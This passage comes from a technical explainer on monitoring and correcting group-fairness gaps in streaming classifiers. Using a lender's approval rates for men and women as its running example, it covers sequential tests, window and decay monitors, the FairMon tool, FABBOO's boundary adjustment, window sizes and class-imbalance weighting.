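With 1,000 people in each group, the pointwise interval around the lender's gap of 0.10 just excludes zero. The uniform interval still includes zero, and if the gap stayed at 0.10, excluding it would take about 4,000 people in each group. The formulas are conservative because they allow for the most variable case, an approval rate of 50%, and because adding the margins allows for both rates being wrong in opposite directions at once.

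Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct narrower uniformly valid intervals, which are at most twice as wide as ordinary ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size. If that ratio held for the lender, its margin would be under 0.08 and it could already conclude that the underlying gap was above zero. The method can also estimate the average to date of a rate that changes over time. This suits an online classifier, although that average is weak evidence of how the latest version behaves.

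*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses sequential tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring, even when the model or the population changes. In a simple test of this kind, an imaginary gambler suspects that the lender favours men. He starts with $1 and bets a fifth of his money on each pair of applicants, one man and one woman. If only the man gets a loan, the gambler's money grows by 20%. If only the woman does, it shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same.

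If the lender is fair, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1. By Ville's inequality, his chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence of bias at the usual 5% level, however often the lender checks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends the inequality for continuous monitoring. With approval rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, the gambler would need roughly 250 pairs on average to reach $20. This is much faster than the uniform interval because the test detects only bias against women and doesn't measure its size.

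A lender with a tolerance above zero has to show that the underlying gap exceeds that tolerance, which is harder than showing that it exceeds zero. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observed gap of 0.10 is only 2.6 standard errors above the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests for gaps above a tolerance while trying to use as few queries as possible. But it audits a deployed model on a fixed pool of held-out cases, so a lender whose model keeps learning would have to repeat the audit.

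### How a long record hides new discrimination

Suppose the lender has approved 30% of 100,000 men and 30% of 100,000 women. An update to the model then goes wrong, and it approves 30% of the next 1,000 men but only 10% of the next 1,000 women. These women face a gap of 0.20 and lose 200 approvals, but the cumulative gap is:

30,300/101,000 − 30,100/101,000 ≈ **0.002**

Because of this dilution, with a tolerance of 0.05, about 33,000 women would face the new bias and lose some 6,700 approvals before the cumulative gap reached the limit. If the bias had begun after only 1,000 women, the gap would have reached it after about 330 more. A long record without bias therefore gives a lender room to discriminate, intentionally or not. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* that a long-run average can even hide the deliberate starvation of one party.

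The simplest remedy is to run a window monitor alongside the cumulative one. A monitor that covers the latest 1,000 men and 1,000 women would, on average, reach a gap of 0.05 after 250 women had faced the new bias. However, its measurements are noisier. At a 30% approval rate, the standard error is about 0.02 and doesn't shrink as more decisions arrive. At any one check, a fair lender has about a 1.5% chance of showing a gap above 0.05 in either direction, so false alarms are inevitable over a long stream. The monitor also has to store the decisions in the window so that it can drop the oldest as new ones arrive.

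Decay is a smoother alternative. Before adding each new applicant, the lender multiplies both counters for that applicant's group by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.999, so old decisions gradually lose weight. The lender doesn't have to store past decisions. In the same example, the decayed gap would reach 0.05 after about 290 women and 0.126 after 1,000. At a 30% approval rate, the gap's standard error settles at about 0.015.

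In the same paper on discounted sums, Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can estimate discounted measures of underlying rates beyond a certain precision, because old decisions stop adding information. They also study measures that give weight to decisions made after a given moment, so that later treatment can compensate for earlier unfairness. A monitor must then wait for later decisions before it can judge fairness at that moment. No fixed waiting time guarantees an exact verdict, but a finite wait is enough if a small error is allowed.

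A lender could also reset its counters periodically, for instance after every 10,000 women. This needs almost no memory, but how quickly it detects a new bias depends on when the bias starts. If the bias starts 5,000 women into a period, about 1,700 more women would face it before the gap reached 0.05. The record is too short to trust just after a reset, so every period needs its own burn-in.

Windows, decay and resets all discard or down-weight old losses. If the lender refused too many women last year and treats both groups equally now, a recent window will show no gap, although the cumulative record still shows the shortfall. Iosifidis and colleagues tested a variant of FABBOO that monitored chunks of 1,000 cases. Its cumulative gap averaged 0.052, against 0.0066 for the full method. The comparison favours cumulative monitoring, but the variant adjusted its boundary less often and was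 much less accurate on most datasets, so cumulative monitoring alone doesn't explain the difference. On the COMPAS data, the variant's gap was smaller than the full method's, at 0.008 against 0.018.

It therefore makes sense to use the cumulative gap to record what has happened to women overall, and a window or decay to detect new problems. The two measures need different tolerances. For the lender above, a tolerance of 0.01 would be reasonable for a cumulative record of 100,000 people in each group but useless for a window of 1,000.

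### Monitoring tools

The calculations are light enough to run alongside almost any classifier. Henzinger and colleagues' monitors for lending and college admissions took less than a millisecond to update after each observation. Describing the measure precisely takes more work, particularly when decisions and outcomes arrive at different times.

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* uses RTLola, a language for writing monitors of live data. A user names the incoming streams, such as applicants' sex and the lender's decisions, and writes formulas that compute new streams from them. A trigger raises a warning when a condition becomes true. For COMPAS, the monitor kept each defendant's record open for 730 days after the risk assessment, added the result to the group's counters and then deleted the record. Once outcomes were available after two years, the monitor took less than a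 month to establish a gap above 0.1 in false positive rates between black and white defendants.

The paper also compared RTLola with the ordinary database SQLite and the streaming database RisingWave. RTLola was faster than both. SQLite took more than 100 seconds to compute a measure that compared groups within each university seminar for 500 applicants.

RTLola specifications were long and easy to get wrong, so its developers built a simpler tool, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) describe in *FairMon*. FairMon adds operators for conditional probabilities and displays the results as live graphs, with dashed lines for limits and red bars for violations. With true-or-false inputs for approval and for each sex, the lender could monitor cumulative statistical parity in one line:

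`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: man) - approved.prob(given: woman)) > 0.05`

Adding a duration to each probability turns this into a window monitor, and adding a prior and a confidence smooths the estimates. The new operators shortened the true positive half of the COMPAS specification from 30 lines to 13. FairMon's windows cover a period of time rather than a number of cases, so the estimates are noisier in months with fewer applicants.

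Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a European Union database in which large online platforms report their content moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently moderated over 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends. The graph used daily rates, which showed a weekly pattern that a cumulative rate would have averaged out.

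FairMon's triggers compare an estimate with a fixed limit, so the user must control false alarms by choosing the limit, prior and confidence. Henzinger and colleagues' monitors produce intervals with a stated error probability, but they rely on assumptions about the system's behavior. The most general version assumes the system has already settled into a stable long-run pattern, which an online classifier may never do.

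## Moving the decision boundary to close the cumulative gap

When the cumulative gap exceeds the lender's tolerance, the lender can lower the decision boundary for women. FABBOO does this automatically and repeats the calculation as each applicant arrives. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi first described the rule in *FABBOO* (2020), and Iosifidis and colleagues extended it to predictive equality a year later. The method also adjusts training so that the model learns both labels, but the boundary rule is separate and could work with almost any classifier that produces scores.

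### From a gap to a new boundary

Once the gap is above the tolerance, FABBOO calculates n, the number of extra decisions that would have put women level with men. The formula depends on the measure, and the result is rounded down to a whole number:

| Measure | n |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | women so far × men's approval rate − women approved |
| Equal opportunity | women who repay × approval rate of men who repay − women who repay and got approval |
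| Predictive equality | women who default × refusal rate of men who default − women who default and got a refusal |

For the lender that has approved 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, statistical parity gives:

n = 1,000 × 0.30 − 200 = **100**

This is the same shortfall as before, the cumulative gap multiplied by the number of women.

Predictive equality needs care because n is then the number of extra refusals. In the first lending table, the lender refused 75 of the 100 women and 70% of the men who would default, so n = 100 × 0.70 − 75 = −5. Because n is negative, the rule does nothing, even though the lender is treating women more harshly. The rule would act only if the lender were more lenient towards women, and it would then refuse more of them. That makes sense where the negative decision is the favourable one, such as a prediction that a defendant won't reoffend. A lender that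 wants to protect women from refusals would have to reverse the rule.

To turn n into a boundary for statistical parity or equal opportunity, FABBOO keeps a sliding window of the latest M women who repaid, together with their scores. It picks out those the lender wrongly refused and sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. The n-th score becomes θ, the new boundary for women:

approve if the applicant is a woman and her score ≥ θ; otherwise apply the ordinary boundary of 0.5

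Suppose the 100th score on the list is 0.41. The lender now approves women who score at least 0.41, while men still need 0.5. Everyone on the list scored below 0.5, so this rule can lower the women's boundary but never raise it above the men's. The rule resembles Fish and colleagues' batch method, which keeps shifting the boundary on stored data until it reaches parity. FABBOO instead estimates the boundary in one step and revises it later.

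Early in the stream, the window may contain fewer than n wrongly refused women. FABBOO then uses the highest score on the list, which is the smallest change available. With 100 women on the list, the boundary is 0.41, but with 99 it might be 0.499. A small change is sensible when the record is short and the gap is mostly noise, but it also means the correction is weakest when the shortfall is large compared with the window.

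The list contains only women who repaid, but the new boundary applies to every woman. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 women would repay, and the window holds all 600. With a boundary of 0.41, the lender would have approved 100 more of these 600 and perhaps 50 more women who would default, raising women's approval rate from 20% to 35%.

If the lender had ranked all the women it refused, whether or not they would repay, the 100th score might have been 0.44. A boundary of 0.44 would have raised the women's rate to only 30%, the same as the men's, so the shortfall would have stopped growing but not shrunk. Ranking all the refused women requires no true labels, but the lender would need a lower boundary to make up past losses.

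### Repaying the shortfall

Suppose later applicants resemble earlier ones, so the lender approves 35% of new women and 30% of new men. Every 100 women then receive five more approvals than they would at the men's rate. The time needed to close the gap is:

n/(women's new rate − men's rate) = 100/(0.35 − 0.30) = **2,000 women**

By then the lender has approved 200 + 700 = 900 of 3,000 women, which is 30%. The result is sensitive to the new rate:

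| Women's new approval rate | Women needed to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 31% | 10,000 |
| 35% | 2,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 |

While the lender is closing the cumulative gap, the recent gap is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, in the women's favour. Anyone looking only at recent decisions would conclude that the lender discriminates against men. The lender should run a window monitor alongside its cumulative record, but the two will give different results for the whole period. It needs to know that a correction is under way before it reacts to the window monitor's alarm.

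The lender needs a reversal of this kind to make up past losses. With equal approval rates from now on, the cumulative gap would fall to 0.05 after another 1,000 women and to 0.01 after another 9,000, but only because the same 100 missing loans would be averaged over more women. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give a simple example with two university lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters. If they split each new semester's three courses equally, the five-course difference remains. If the second lecturer teaches all three courses next semester and 2.5 of the three after that, both reach nine, although each of those two semesters looks unfair on its own.

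Torres and colleagues also consider giving older unfairness less weight. They multiply the weight of past semesters by a discount factor each time a new semester begins, and score fairness from 0 to 1. If teaching loads are equal from then on, the score reaches 0.99 after two semesters with a factor of 0.25, five with 0.5 and 26 with 0.9. A lender that did the same would need a shorter reversal, or none, but it would not fully make up for past losses.

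The figure of 2,000 women assumes that the boundary stays at 0.41, but FABBOO recalculates n as the shortfall changes. When the shortfall drops to 80, FABBOO moves the boundary from the 100th score on the list to the 80th. If the list never changed, this would raise the boundary, and the shortfall would shrink more slowly. It would stop shrinking at about 67, where FABBOO would accept just enough women to match the men's rate.

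The list does change, however, because it contains only misclassified cases. A woman who scores 0.45 and repays no longer joins it, since the lender now approves her. As older refusals leave the window, the list loses its highest scores and the n-th score drops, so the correction can continue. Anyone implementing the rule should therefore list only the women the lender refused, not every woman who scored below 0.5.

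### Who benefits from the repayment

The obvious objection is that the women who benefit aren't the women who lost out. A woman the lender wrongly refused in January still has no loan when the gap closes in June. In the teaching example, the lecturer who did too much work later gets a lighter load, but most loan applicants don't apply again.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) measures fairness for individuals, comparing each person's position with the average at every point in time and adding up the differences. It suggests squaring each person's total before adding the totals together as one way to judge a whole history, so that one woman's surplus can't cancel another's deficit. By that standard, the lender's 100 extra loans could make the history less fair, even as FABBOO's count for women as a group returns to zero.

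One reply is that only a third of the correction makes up for past decisions. At a boundary of 0.5, 400 of the next 2,000 women would get loans. At the men's rate 600 would, and at 35% 700 would. If the model scores women too low, the first 200 extra loans end discrimination against the women applying now, and the objection applies only to the last 100. This reply depends on the gap being the lender's fault, and is weaker if women in this population do repay loans less often.

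Another reply is that men lose nothing if the lender can increase its total lending, because their boundary stays at 0.5 and the lender still approves 30% of them. If the lender has a fixed amount to lend, it must fund the extra loans to women by refusing men it would otherwise have approved, and those men had no part in the earlier refusals.

One could also argue that the harm was partly collective. If word spread that the lender turned women down, some would have stopped applying, and visibly better treatment for a time might bring them back. This is a reasonable argument for favouring women who apply later, but doing so does not compensate the woman the lender refused in January.

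It may be best to compensate the refused women directly, who are already on FABBOO's list. If the lender reopened and approved the top 100 applications on the list, it would have approved 300 of 1,000 women, and the gap would close without any reversal. Some of the women will have borrowed elsewhere or no longer need the money. The lender would also have to know who would have repaid, which here follows from the starting assumption. But where the lender can contact past applicants, this seems fairer than giving the loans to other people.

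Ending the correction raises a further problem, because later decisions may then be harsher than earlier ones. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, propose that a decision is fair if the person does at least about as well as similar people did before, so decisions may become more lenient over time but not harsher. They compare this to legal precedent, and to the way new laws usually change future rulings but not past ones.

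Lowering the women's boundary from 0.5 to 0.41 meets this standard for women, but raising it again does not, because a woman with a score of 0.45 would be refused in July after a similar woman got a loan in May. A man with the same score could complain as soon as the correction began, unless sex counts as a relevant difference. The lender could treat women consistently by moving their boundary once, to the equal-rate level of 0.44, and leaving it there, but the original 100 losses would remain.

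Gupta and Kamble also examine a stricter rule under which similar people must receive similar decisions regardless of when they apply. The lender could then never lower the boundary, because it would have to keep refusing applicants similar to those it refused early on. This rule is hard to defend when a lender has discovered a mistake, so the one-sided version is more plausible.

The difference in treatment between similar people can be large. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, tested FABBOO on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income, and measured how much a classifier's results depended on a person's recorded sex when everything else stayed the same. This dependence was 30% when FABBOO aimed for statistical parity and 8.5% when it aimed for equal opportunity. Their own method, which changes the training data instead of the boundary, scored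 3.3% but left a statistical parity gap of 0.21. Much of the 30% therefore comes from giving each sex a different boundary to remove a large gap.

### Why the gap can exceed the tolerance

The tolerance determines when a correction starts but doesn't limit how large the gap can become, because lowering the boundary changes only the decisions on women who apply afterwards. If few women apply, or few score above the new boundary, the gap can stay the same or keep growing. With 1,000 women already in the record, closing a gap of 0.10 would take many new female applicants, even if the classifier approved all of them.

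In experiments by Iosifidis and colleagues, FABBOO finished a stream of 21,443 loan records with a statistical parity gap of 0.0317, more than 300 times the tolerance of 0.0001. The 2020 version finished with a gap of 0.0051 on the same dataset with the same tolerance. The two versions train their models differently, so the final gap evidently depended on much more than the tolerance.

In the tests by Lammers and colleagues, the tolerance was 0.001. FABBOO's statistical parity gap was 0.0019 on the Adult data and 0.0006 on the larger KDD Census data, while its equal opportunity gap was about 0.018 on both. The equal opportunity gaps are probably larger partly because this measure is calculated only from people with a positive label, who make up 6.2% of the KDD data. With fewer people counted, each decision moves the rate further.

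Delay makes the gap harder to control. A new bias shows up slowly in a long record, so n may be in the thousands by the time the correction begins. If the lender is 1,000 approvals behind and favours women by five percentage points, it needs 20,000 women to catch up. The window adds further delay because it contains only women whose true labels have arrived.

A correction can also go too far. Suppose the lender reviews its boundary once a month and sets it to 0.41 when the shortfall is 100. If the shortfall disappears in the second week, the lender still approves 35% of women for the rest of the month, and women move ahead of men. Recalculating more often reduces this risk. The lender also needs a rule for what to do once the gap closes. Returning to 0.5 while the model is still biased would reopen the gap, but a boundary of 0.44 would keep the two approval rates equal.

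The variant of FABBOO that monitors chunks of 1,000 cases often overshot. In tests by Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, it ended with a cumulative gap against the non-protected group on six of seven datasets, as large as −0.097 on synthetic data. Its boundary also swung widely. But in the 2021 experiments, the variant overshot on only some datasets and left a large gap against the protected group on others. One would expect both outcomes from a boundary that responds late.

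Overshoot can happen even with an up-to-date record if conditions are about to change. In the teaching example, suppose the lecturer with 8.5 courses cannot teach the semester after next. If the other lecturer takes all three courses in both semesters, he ends up with 9.5, more than his colleague. Torres and colleagues show that a planner who knows about the absence can assign the other lecturer 2.5 courses first and three afterwards, which leaves both with nine. FABBOO does not forecast such changes. If the lender is about to deploy a model update that removes most of the bias, a boundary of 0.41 based on the old model will be too generous.

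Scores in the window can also become out of date, because each comes from the model in use when the woman applied, and an online classifier has changed many times since. Suppose an update raises all women's scores by 0.05. The 100th score in the window is still 0.41, but a boundary set there now admits women who would previously have scored 0.36. If the update lowers scores, the same boundary may exclude the women it was meant to admit.

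The lender could fix this by rescoring everyone in the window with the current model. It would have to store each woman's features as well as her score, and run the model on up to M cases at every update. Rescoring wouldn't help if the link between features and repayment has changed, since repayment records from a boom may be poor predictors of who will repay in a slump.

### A correction in one direction

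FABBOO treats one group as protected for the entire stream and corrects only gaps against that group. Suppose the model starts to favour women, so that the lender has approved 3,500 of 10,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men. The cumulative gap is then −0.05. This is below the tolerance, so the rule corrects neither this gap nor any more negative one.

Iosifidis and colleagues say FABBOO avoided reverse discrimination in their experiments, but they plan to adjust the boundary for the other group too. Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022), who include one of FABBOO's creators, say outright in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes* that FABBOO cannot handle reverse discrimination.

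The simplest remedy is to add a copy of the rule with the groups swapped. For the lender above, n for men is 10,000 × 0.35 − 3,000 = 500. The lender would find the 500th-highest score among the men it wrongly refused and lower the men's boundary to that score. It could instead raise the women's boundary, which would keep total lending down but refuse women who currently qualify.

A one-sided rule also responds unevenly to chance. If women happen to fall slightly behind in a fair lender's record, FABBOO lowers their boundary, but it does nothing if men fall slightly behind. Over a long stream, this tends to tilt a fair lender towards women, although the effect would be small if the tolerance were well above the noise. With a two-sided rule and a tolerance of 0.0001, the lender would instead keep switching between the two corrections.

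Badar and colleagues built a two-sided correction into Naïve Bayes, a classifier that works from running counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. When the gap against the protected group exceeds the tolerance, their method counts a fraction λ of that group's negative cases as positive and the same fraction of the other group's positive cases as negative. When the gap is below minus the tolerance, it does the reverse. The total number of cases stays the same, but unlike FABBOO, the method makes approval harder for one group while making it easier for the other.

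The choice of λ determines how fast the gap closes. On the Adult census data, Badar and colleagues found the following, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases:

| λ | Effect on the cumulative gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Falls to zero almost at once | 75.1% |
| 0.001 | Small and stable after about 20,000 people | 78.6% |
| 0.0001 | Still falling when the data run out | 79.9% |
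| 0.00001 | Does not fall | 80.4% |

Fast correction lowered balanced accuracy by about five percentage points compared with almost no correction. The researchers chose 0.001 as a compromise. A later version, *Fair-CMNB* (Badar and Fisichella, 2024), tunes the correction automatically as the stream runs to find a good trade-off between balanced accuracy and the gap.

Two-sided correction doesn't guarantee that the gap stays within the tolerance either. Badar and colleagues set their tolerance to 0.000001, and their full method finished a bank marketing stream with a gap of −0.0058. That gap is small in practical terms, but it is thousands of times the tolerance and disadvantages the group the method started out favouring.

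### Choosing the window size

FABBOO has no setting for the strength of its correction, but its window size M affects that strength, much as λ does in the Naïve Bayes method. For a given shortfall, a longer window produces a weaker correction. With 600 repaying women in the window, the lender's 100th score was 0.41 and women's approval rate rose by 15 points. Suppose the window instead holds 6,000 repaying women from 10,000 applications by women. Ten times as many wrongly refused women now have scores just below 0.5, so the 100th score is about 0.49. The new boundary adds only 150 approvals per 10,000 women, which raises their approval rate by 1.5 points.

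If the model still approves 20% of women at the ordinary boundary, the lowered boundary raises their rate only to 21.5%, and the shortfall keeps growing. The shortfall would have to reach almost 670 before the boundary was low enough for women's approval rate to match the men's 30%, unless older refusals left the window first. A long window therefore lets a larger shortfall build up even if the applicants don't change.

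Iosifidis and colleagues tested M at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 on synthetic streams with three kinds of drift. They also varied the amount of bias in the data so that the boundary had to keep moving.

In the sudden drift test, the average feature values jumped once. Results were the same for every window of 1,000 or more because those windows still contained cases from before the jump. Only the window of 500 had dropped them, and it produced a smaller gap. In the gradual test, the averages moved continuously in small steps. The recurring test was similar, except that the averages later returned to their original values. In the gradual and recurring tests, windows of 1,000 and 2,000 discarded outdated cases while those of 5,000 and 10,000 did not, and the differences in fairness were larger than under sudden drift.

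Small windows were fairer throughout, and large ones predicted slightly better. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute the small difference in predictive performance to the simplicity of the synthetic data, and expect small windows to reduce accuracy more on real data. In *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning*, Lammers, Vaquet and colleagues (2025) note that the field lacks suitable test data with drift, and propose a way to generate more realistic streams from the causal relations in existing datasets. Until someone repeats the window tests on such data, the ranking of window sizes is more useful than the exact numbers.

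The numbers also don't transfer directly because M counts only protected people with a positive label. If half of the lender's applicants are women and 60% of the women repay, a window covers many more applications than its size suggests:

| M | Applications covered | Time at 1,000 applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,667 | under 2 months |
| 1,000 | 3,333 | over 3 months |
| 2,000 | 6,667 | nearly 7 months |
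| 5,000 | 16,667 | nearly 17 months |
| 10,000 | 33,333 | nearly 3 years |

When positive labels are rare, the window may never discard anything. In their main experiments, Iosifidis and colleagues used M = 2,000 on every dataset, but the law school graduates dataset has 18,692 people and only about 1,840 positive labels for both sexes combined. The window never filled, so it covered the whole history, which a sliding window is supposed to avoid. This did no harm in the experiment because the researchers had shuffled the data and there was no drift, but a lender that copied the setting could end up with a boundary based on applicants from years ago.

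The window must also be large enough to hold at least n wrongly refused women. Otherwise, FABBOO falls back on the highest score and barely moves the boundary. If the lender wrongly refuses 75% of the women who would repay, a window of 500 contains about 375 wrongly refused women, which is enough for a shortfall of 100 but not 400.

For this lender, an M of about 1,000 would be a reasonable start. It covers a little over three months of applications and leaves room for a shortfall of several hundred. The lender could then replay its past applications in date order with a few different values of M, and check the cumulative gap, the recent gap and the accuracy on both labels. If its market can change within weeks, it should try smaller windows first, and correct early enough that the shortfall never outgrows them.

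## Keeping the classifier accurate when classes are unbalanced and data change

Moving the boundary works only if the classifier can tell the two labels apart, and a small gap doesn't show that it can.

### How refusing nearly everyone produces a small gap

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and the lender approves 1% of all applicants. Even if every approval went to a man, the men's rate would be 2% and the women's zero, so the statistical parity gap could not exceed 0.02. If the lender approved 40%, the gap could reach 0.80. A classifier can therefore shrink its gap by approving fewer people.

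Iosifidis and colleagues tested FAHT, a decision tree designed for fairness, on 311,367 New York police records, about 21% of which had the positive label, felony. FAHT's final cumulative gap was −0.0007, close to the ideal of zero. But it identified only about 250 of the 66,500 felonies, a recall of 0.37%. Its balanced accuracy was 50.1%, and random guessing would get 50%. These figures imply that it labeled only about 0.2% of records positive, so the gap could only be small.

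Approving nearly everyone has the same effect. On the same data, the variant of FABBOO that monitors chunks had a gap of 0.0003 and a recall of 99.9%, but it classified only 0.2% of the negative cases correctly. The full method looks as fair as the other two, with a gap of 0.0002, but it is the only useful one of the three, with a recall of 51% and a balanced accuracy of 62%.

The ratio between the groups' rates is harder to improve in this way. In tests by Lammers and colleagues on the KDD Census data, FAHT's statistical parity gap was 0.024, compared with 0.076 in the true labels, but women's rate of positive predictions was still 73.5% below men's, close to the 75% difference in the labels. The tree reduced the gap mostly by predicting high incomes for fewer people of both sexes. A lender with a low approval rate should therefore check the ratio and the recall before trusting a small gap.

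### Giving both labels equal weight

FABBOO uses online boosting, in which a series of small decision trees vote on each case. Iosifidis and colleagues used 20 trees. When a true label arrives, the case goes through the trees in order, and each tree trains on it with a weight that depends on how the earlier trees did. The first tree always uses a weight of 1. After tree i has trained, the method calculates the next tree's weight:

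q_i = q_(i−1) + c_i − γ/(2 + γ)

w_(i+1) = min{(1 − γ)^(q_i/2), 1}

Here q starts at zero, c is 1 if the tree classifies the case correctly and −1 if not, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a case that the first 19 trees all classify correctly has a weight of 0.39 at the last tree, while a case that they all misclassify still has a weight of 1. Difficult cases therefore have more influence on the later trees.

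This doesn't stop a common label from dominating, so FABBOO also keeps a running share W for each label:

new W = λ × old W + (1 − λ) × (1 if the latest case has this label, otherwise 0)

The decay factor λ determines how slowly old cases lose influence. The imbalance index is the share of positive cases minus the share of negative cases. FABBOO divides the weight of each positive case by 1 + the index and the weight of each negative case by 1 − the index.

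Suppose the lender offers a very risky type of loan that only 20% of applicants would repay. The index is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.6, so the multipliers are:

positive cases: 1/(1 − 0.6) = **2.5**

negative cases: 1/(1 + 0.6) = **0.625**

Among 100 applicants, the 20 who would repay each have a weight of 2.5 and the 80 who would default each have a weight of 0.625, so both groups have a total weight of 50. If repayment later becomes more common than default, the larger weight shifts to defaulters without anyone having to specify which label is rare.

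When Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO without this correction, balanced accuracy averaged 64.5% over nine datasets, compared with 71.1% for the full method. Recall on the police records fell from 51% to 6%. But the version without the correction did slightly better on loan records with almost equal numbers of each label, at 68.7% against 66.9%.

Because the first tree's weight is always 1, a single tree gets no correction for class imbalance. This probably explains why going from one tree to ten raised balanced accuracy by 16 to 20 points on the three most unbalanced datasets but by only two points on COMPAS and the loan records. Using more than ten trees made little difference, and running time grew in proportion to the number of trees.

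Correcting for a rare label can widen the gap between groups. On the Adult census data, plain boosting had a recall of 54% and a statistical parity gap of 0.18. C-SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rare label but does not adjust for fairness, had a recall of 80% and a gap of 0.32. FABBOO, which combines its class correction with the boundary rule, had a recall of 71% and a gap of 0.0018.

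The index also doesn't measure each group separately. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and the share who would repay changes from 20% of each group to 30% of men and 10% of women, the index stays at −0.6. Asiaee and Aryan recommend monitoring such changes within groups when a system has to satisfy statistical parity. The lender can do this by keeping one more running share per group.

### How much history to use

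A decay factor of λ gives the class shares a memory of roughly 1/(1 − λ) cases. The main FABBOO experiments used λ = 0.9, which gives a memory of only about ten cases, so the multipliers fluctuate considerably.

They also differ from 2.5 and 0.625 for another reason. FABBOO updates the shares before it weights the new case, so each case slightly increases the apparent frequency of its own label. If the positive share is 20% just before a case arrives, the multipliers are:

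| λ | Approximate memory | If the case is positive | If the case is negative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 cases | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 cases | 1.79 | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 cases | 2.40 | 0.62 | 3.9 |

Equal total weight requires a ratio of 4. A low λ therefore weakens the correction, and a λ of zero turns it off.

Iosifidis and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 0.99 on synthetic streams. With a constant 25% of positive cases, recall was below 60% when λ was under 0.4, and performance changed little above 0.5. When the imbalance steadily increased or decreased, recall rose with λ. When the positive label went from rare to common and back, very high values also hurt performance because the class shares reflected outdated history. In the constant stream, λ did not affect how well FABBOO kept the gap small.

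They recommend a λ between 0.5 and 0.9 and attribute the poor results at low values to fluctuating weights. The table suggests that weak correction at those values also contributes. For very rare labels, even 0.9 may be too low. If 5% of cases are positive, equal weighting requires a multiplier of 10, but the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(2(1 − λ)), which is 5 when λ is 0.9. A lender with a rare and fairly stable label has reason to try higher values too.

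Another option is to let the data determine how long the memory is. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026) compares the latest 64 labels with the 64 before them, then the latest 128 with the previous 128, and so on up to a window of 1,024. It stops extending the window when a statistical test finds a difference at the 1% level.

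Callies and colleagues' classifier finds the 20 most similar cases in its memory and divides the number with each label by that label's share. Suppose 6 of the 20 are positive and the positive share is 20%. An ordinary vote would give a negative prediction, but 6/0.20 = 30 is greater than 14/0.80 = 17.5, so the adjusted prediction is positive. On synthetic streams with changing imbalance, the method matched leading ensembles on a measure that balances the two labels, but had lower overall accuracy. When nothing changed, it generally did worse than the ensembles. The researchers did not test fairness, but FABBOO could use the same windows in place of a fixed λ.

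### Replacing outdated branches

Reweighting helps a classifier learn a rare label, but it doesn't remove rules that have stopped working. FABBOO removes those rules by using adaptive versions of the Hoeffding tree.

A Hoeffding tree learns from each case once and stores only summary counts. In the ideal case it needs constant time and memory per case, according to *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026). Each leaf, or end point, collects cases until one feature is clearly the best for dividing them further. The leaf splits when the best feature's score exceeds the second best's by more than:

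ε = √(R² ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of cases at the leaf, R is the range of the score, and δ is the allowed chance of error. With R = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lead of 0.04 is enough after about 2,160 applicants. An ordinary Hoeffding tree can grow new branches but never removes old ones, so a rule from a construction boom can remain near the top of the tree long after the boom ends.

The adaptive version replaces branches whose performance declines. When a similar tree by Zhang and Zhao detects a decline at a branch, it starts growing an alternative branch at the same point. Both branches learn from new cases, and the alternative takes over if it performs better. Otherwise the tree discards the alternative.

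The tree needs a way to detect when performance has declined. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a common detector, ADWIN, which compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window. ADWIN signals drift if the difference is too large to be chance. Khan and Sadaoui note that detectors of this kind require true labels and can miss changes that don't immediately affect performance.

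A change that affects only a small group is also easy to miss. If women are 10% of applicants and the error rate for women jumps from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12%. The lender could run a separate detector for each group. It should also recalculate its boundary whenever a large branch changes.

### Swapping labels before training

Instead of moving the boundary, a lender can change what the classifier learns from. Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, process the stream in chunks of 1,000. If the classifier's decisions on a chunk show a gap, they swap some of the chunk's labels before training on it. The number of swaps in each group is:

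M = (men approved × all women − women approved × all men)/all applicants

For the first lending table, with 480 of 600 men and 280 of 400 women approved:

M = (480 × 400 − 280 × 600)/1,000 = **24**

The method relabels 24 women from negative to positive and 24 men from positive to negative, so the total number of positives stays the same. It uses a ranking model to choose the cases closest to the boundary, where relabeling should reduce accuracy least. If the chunk's labels matched the lender's decisions, both groups would now have a positive rate of 76%.

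A gentler version changes the weights instead of the labels. Among people with positive labels, women would get a weight of 1.09 and men 0.95. Among those with negative labels, women would get 0.8 and men 1.2. The weighted positive rate would then be 76% for both groups, but in the experiments this worked less well than swapping labels.

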